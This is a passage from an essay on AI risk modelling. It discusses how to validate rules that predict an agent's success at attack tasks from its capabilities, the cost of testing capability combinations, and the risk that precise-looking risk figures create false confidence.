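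The researchers should also predict what happens when they change the system. If the map shows that an attack requires an email account, the agent's success rate should fall to zero without one. If the agent still succeeds, the map is missing a route. Checking these predictions would test whether the rule describes how the attack works, which a good average score alone would not show.

### What success would and would not prove

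A rule that passed would be validated for predicting how often certain kinds of agent complete certain kinds of attack in a test. Evaluators could then use it for similar agents and attacks, and would need to repeat the test as models change. Passing would not show that the rule works for biology or for groups of agents.

The test would not validate an estimate of real-world harm either, because harm also depends on attackers, defenders and damage. Jackson and colleagues, like SaferAI's researchers, suggest checking models of harm in parts, by comparing some of the models' estimates with the results of uplift studies.

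For rare catastrophes, the absence of events gives only an upper limit on their probability. If a kind of attack has not happened in 30 years, and its yearly probability has stayed the same, that probability is unlikely to be above about 10%. This would rule out some very high estimates, but it could not distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. New AI systems may also have already changed the probability.

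### Why not just test whole systems?

A critic could argue that the proposed test shows that an aggregation rule is unnecessary, because anyone who can run the complete task 1,200 times already has the answer the rule is meant to predict. Tests of whole systems also capture dependencies between steps without anyone having to estimate them.

The main objection to testing combinations directly is that there are too many. An agent with 20 capabilities has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million possible subsets. At $168 a run, ten runs for each pair would cost about $320,000, and ten for each subset about $1.8 billion.

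This reply is weaker than the number of combinations makes it seem, because a firm that deploys one agent with all 20 capabilities needs to test that agent, not every subset of its capabilities. The number matters more to a developer whose model will go into thousands of products with different tools, or to a firm deciding which tools to remove. Whole-system tests are also impossible for a model that does not exist yet, and unacceptable if they would mean carrying out an attack with a real pathogen.

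A rule could therefore be most useful for choosing which whole systems to test, and it could do that without accurate probabilities. Suppose 5 of the 190 pairs are dangerous. A rule that ranks all five in its top 40 would save nearly four-fifths of the testing, even if every probability it gives is wrong. Testers would still have to test a random sample of the other 150 pairs, because otherwise a rule that misses dangerous pairs would appear to work well.

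### False precision

Another objection is that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Jackson and colleagues warn that detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures that seem precise. This happened with the Reactor Safety Study. Its executive summary, the part most people read, did not put enough emphasis on how uncertain its probabilities were, and Lewis and colleagues concluded that this had led to its misuse in public debate.

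SaferAI's researchers reply that numbers help experts find exactly where they disagree. Murray and colleagues published detailed estimates for this reason. Suppose two experts both call the risk of AI-assisted ransomware "high", but one expects $100 million in extra damage a year and the other expects $1 billion. With only the word "high", they might not notice that they disagree. If they write down each factor, they may find that they agree on how often attacks succeed and differ only on how many gangs will join in, and they then know what to investigate.

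The reply is convincing if others can follow the calculation. Lewis and colleagues found that the Reactor Safety Study, though quantitative, was so hard to follow that experts struggled to review it. A calculation that can be followed also helps experts more than it helps an official who reads only the total. Experts who resolve their disagreement may still agree on the wrong figure, and only a test against outcomes would reveal the error.

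Analysts can reduce the danger by publishing a range, or by ranking safeguards instead of estimating losses. Two models may give damage estimates that differ tenfold but still show the same safeguard preventing the most damage. Lewis and colleagues recommended that, where data are lacking, analysts map the possible accidents and state the limits of what is known, without being pressed for more than an upper or lower bound. For many combinations of AI capabilities, that would currently mean a diagram of the possible routes to an accident and a very wide range.
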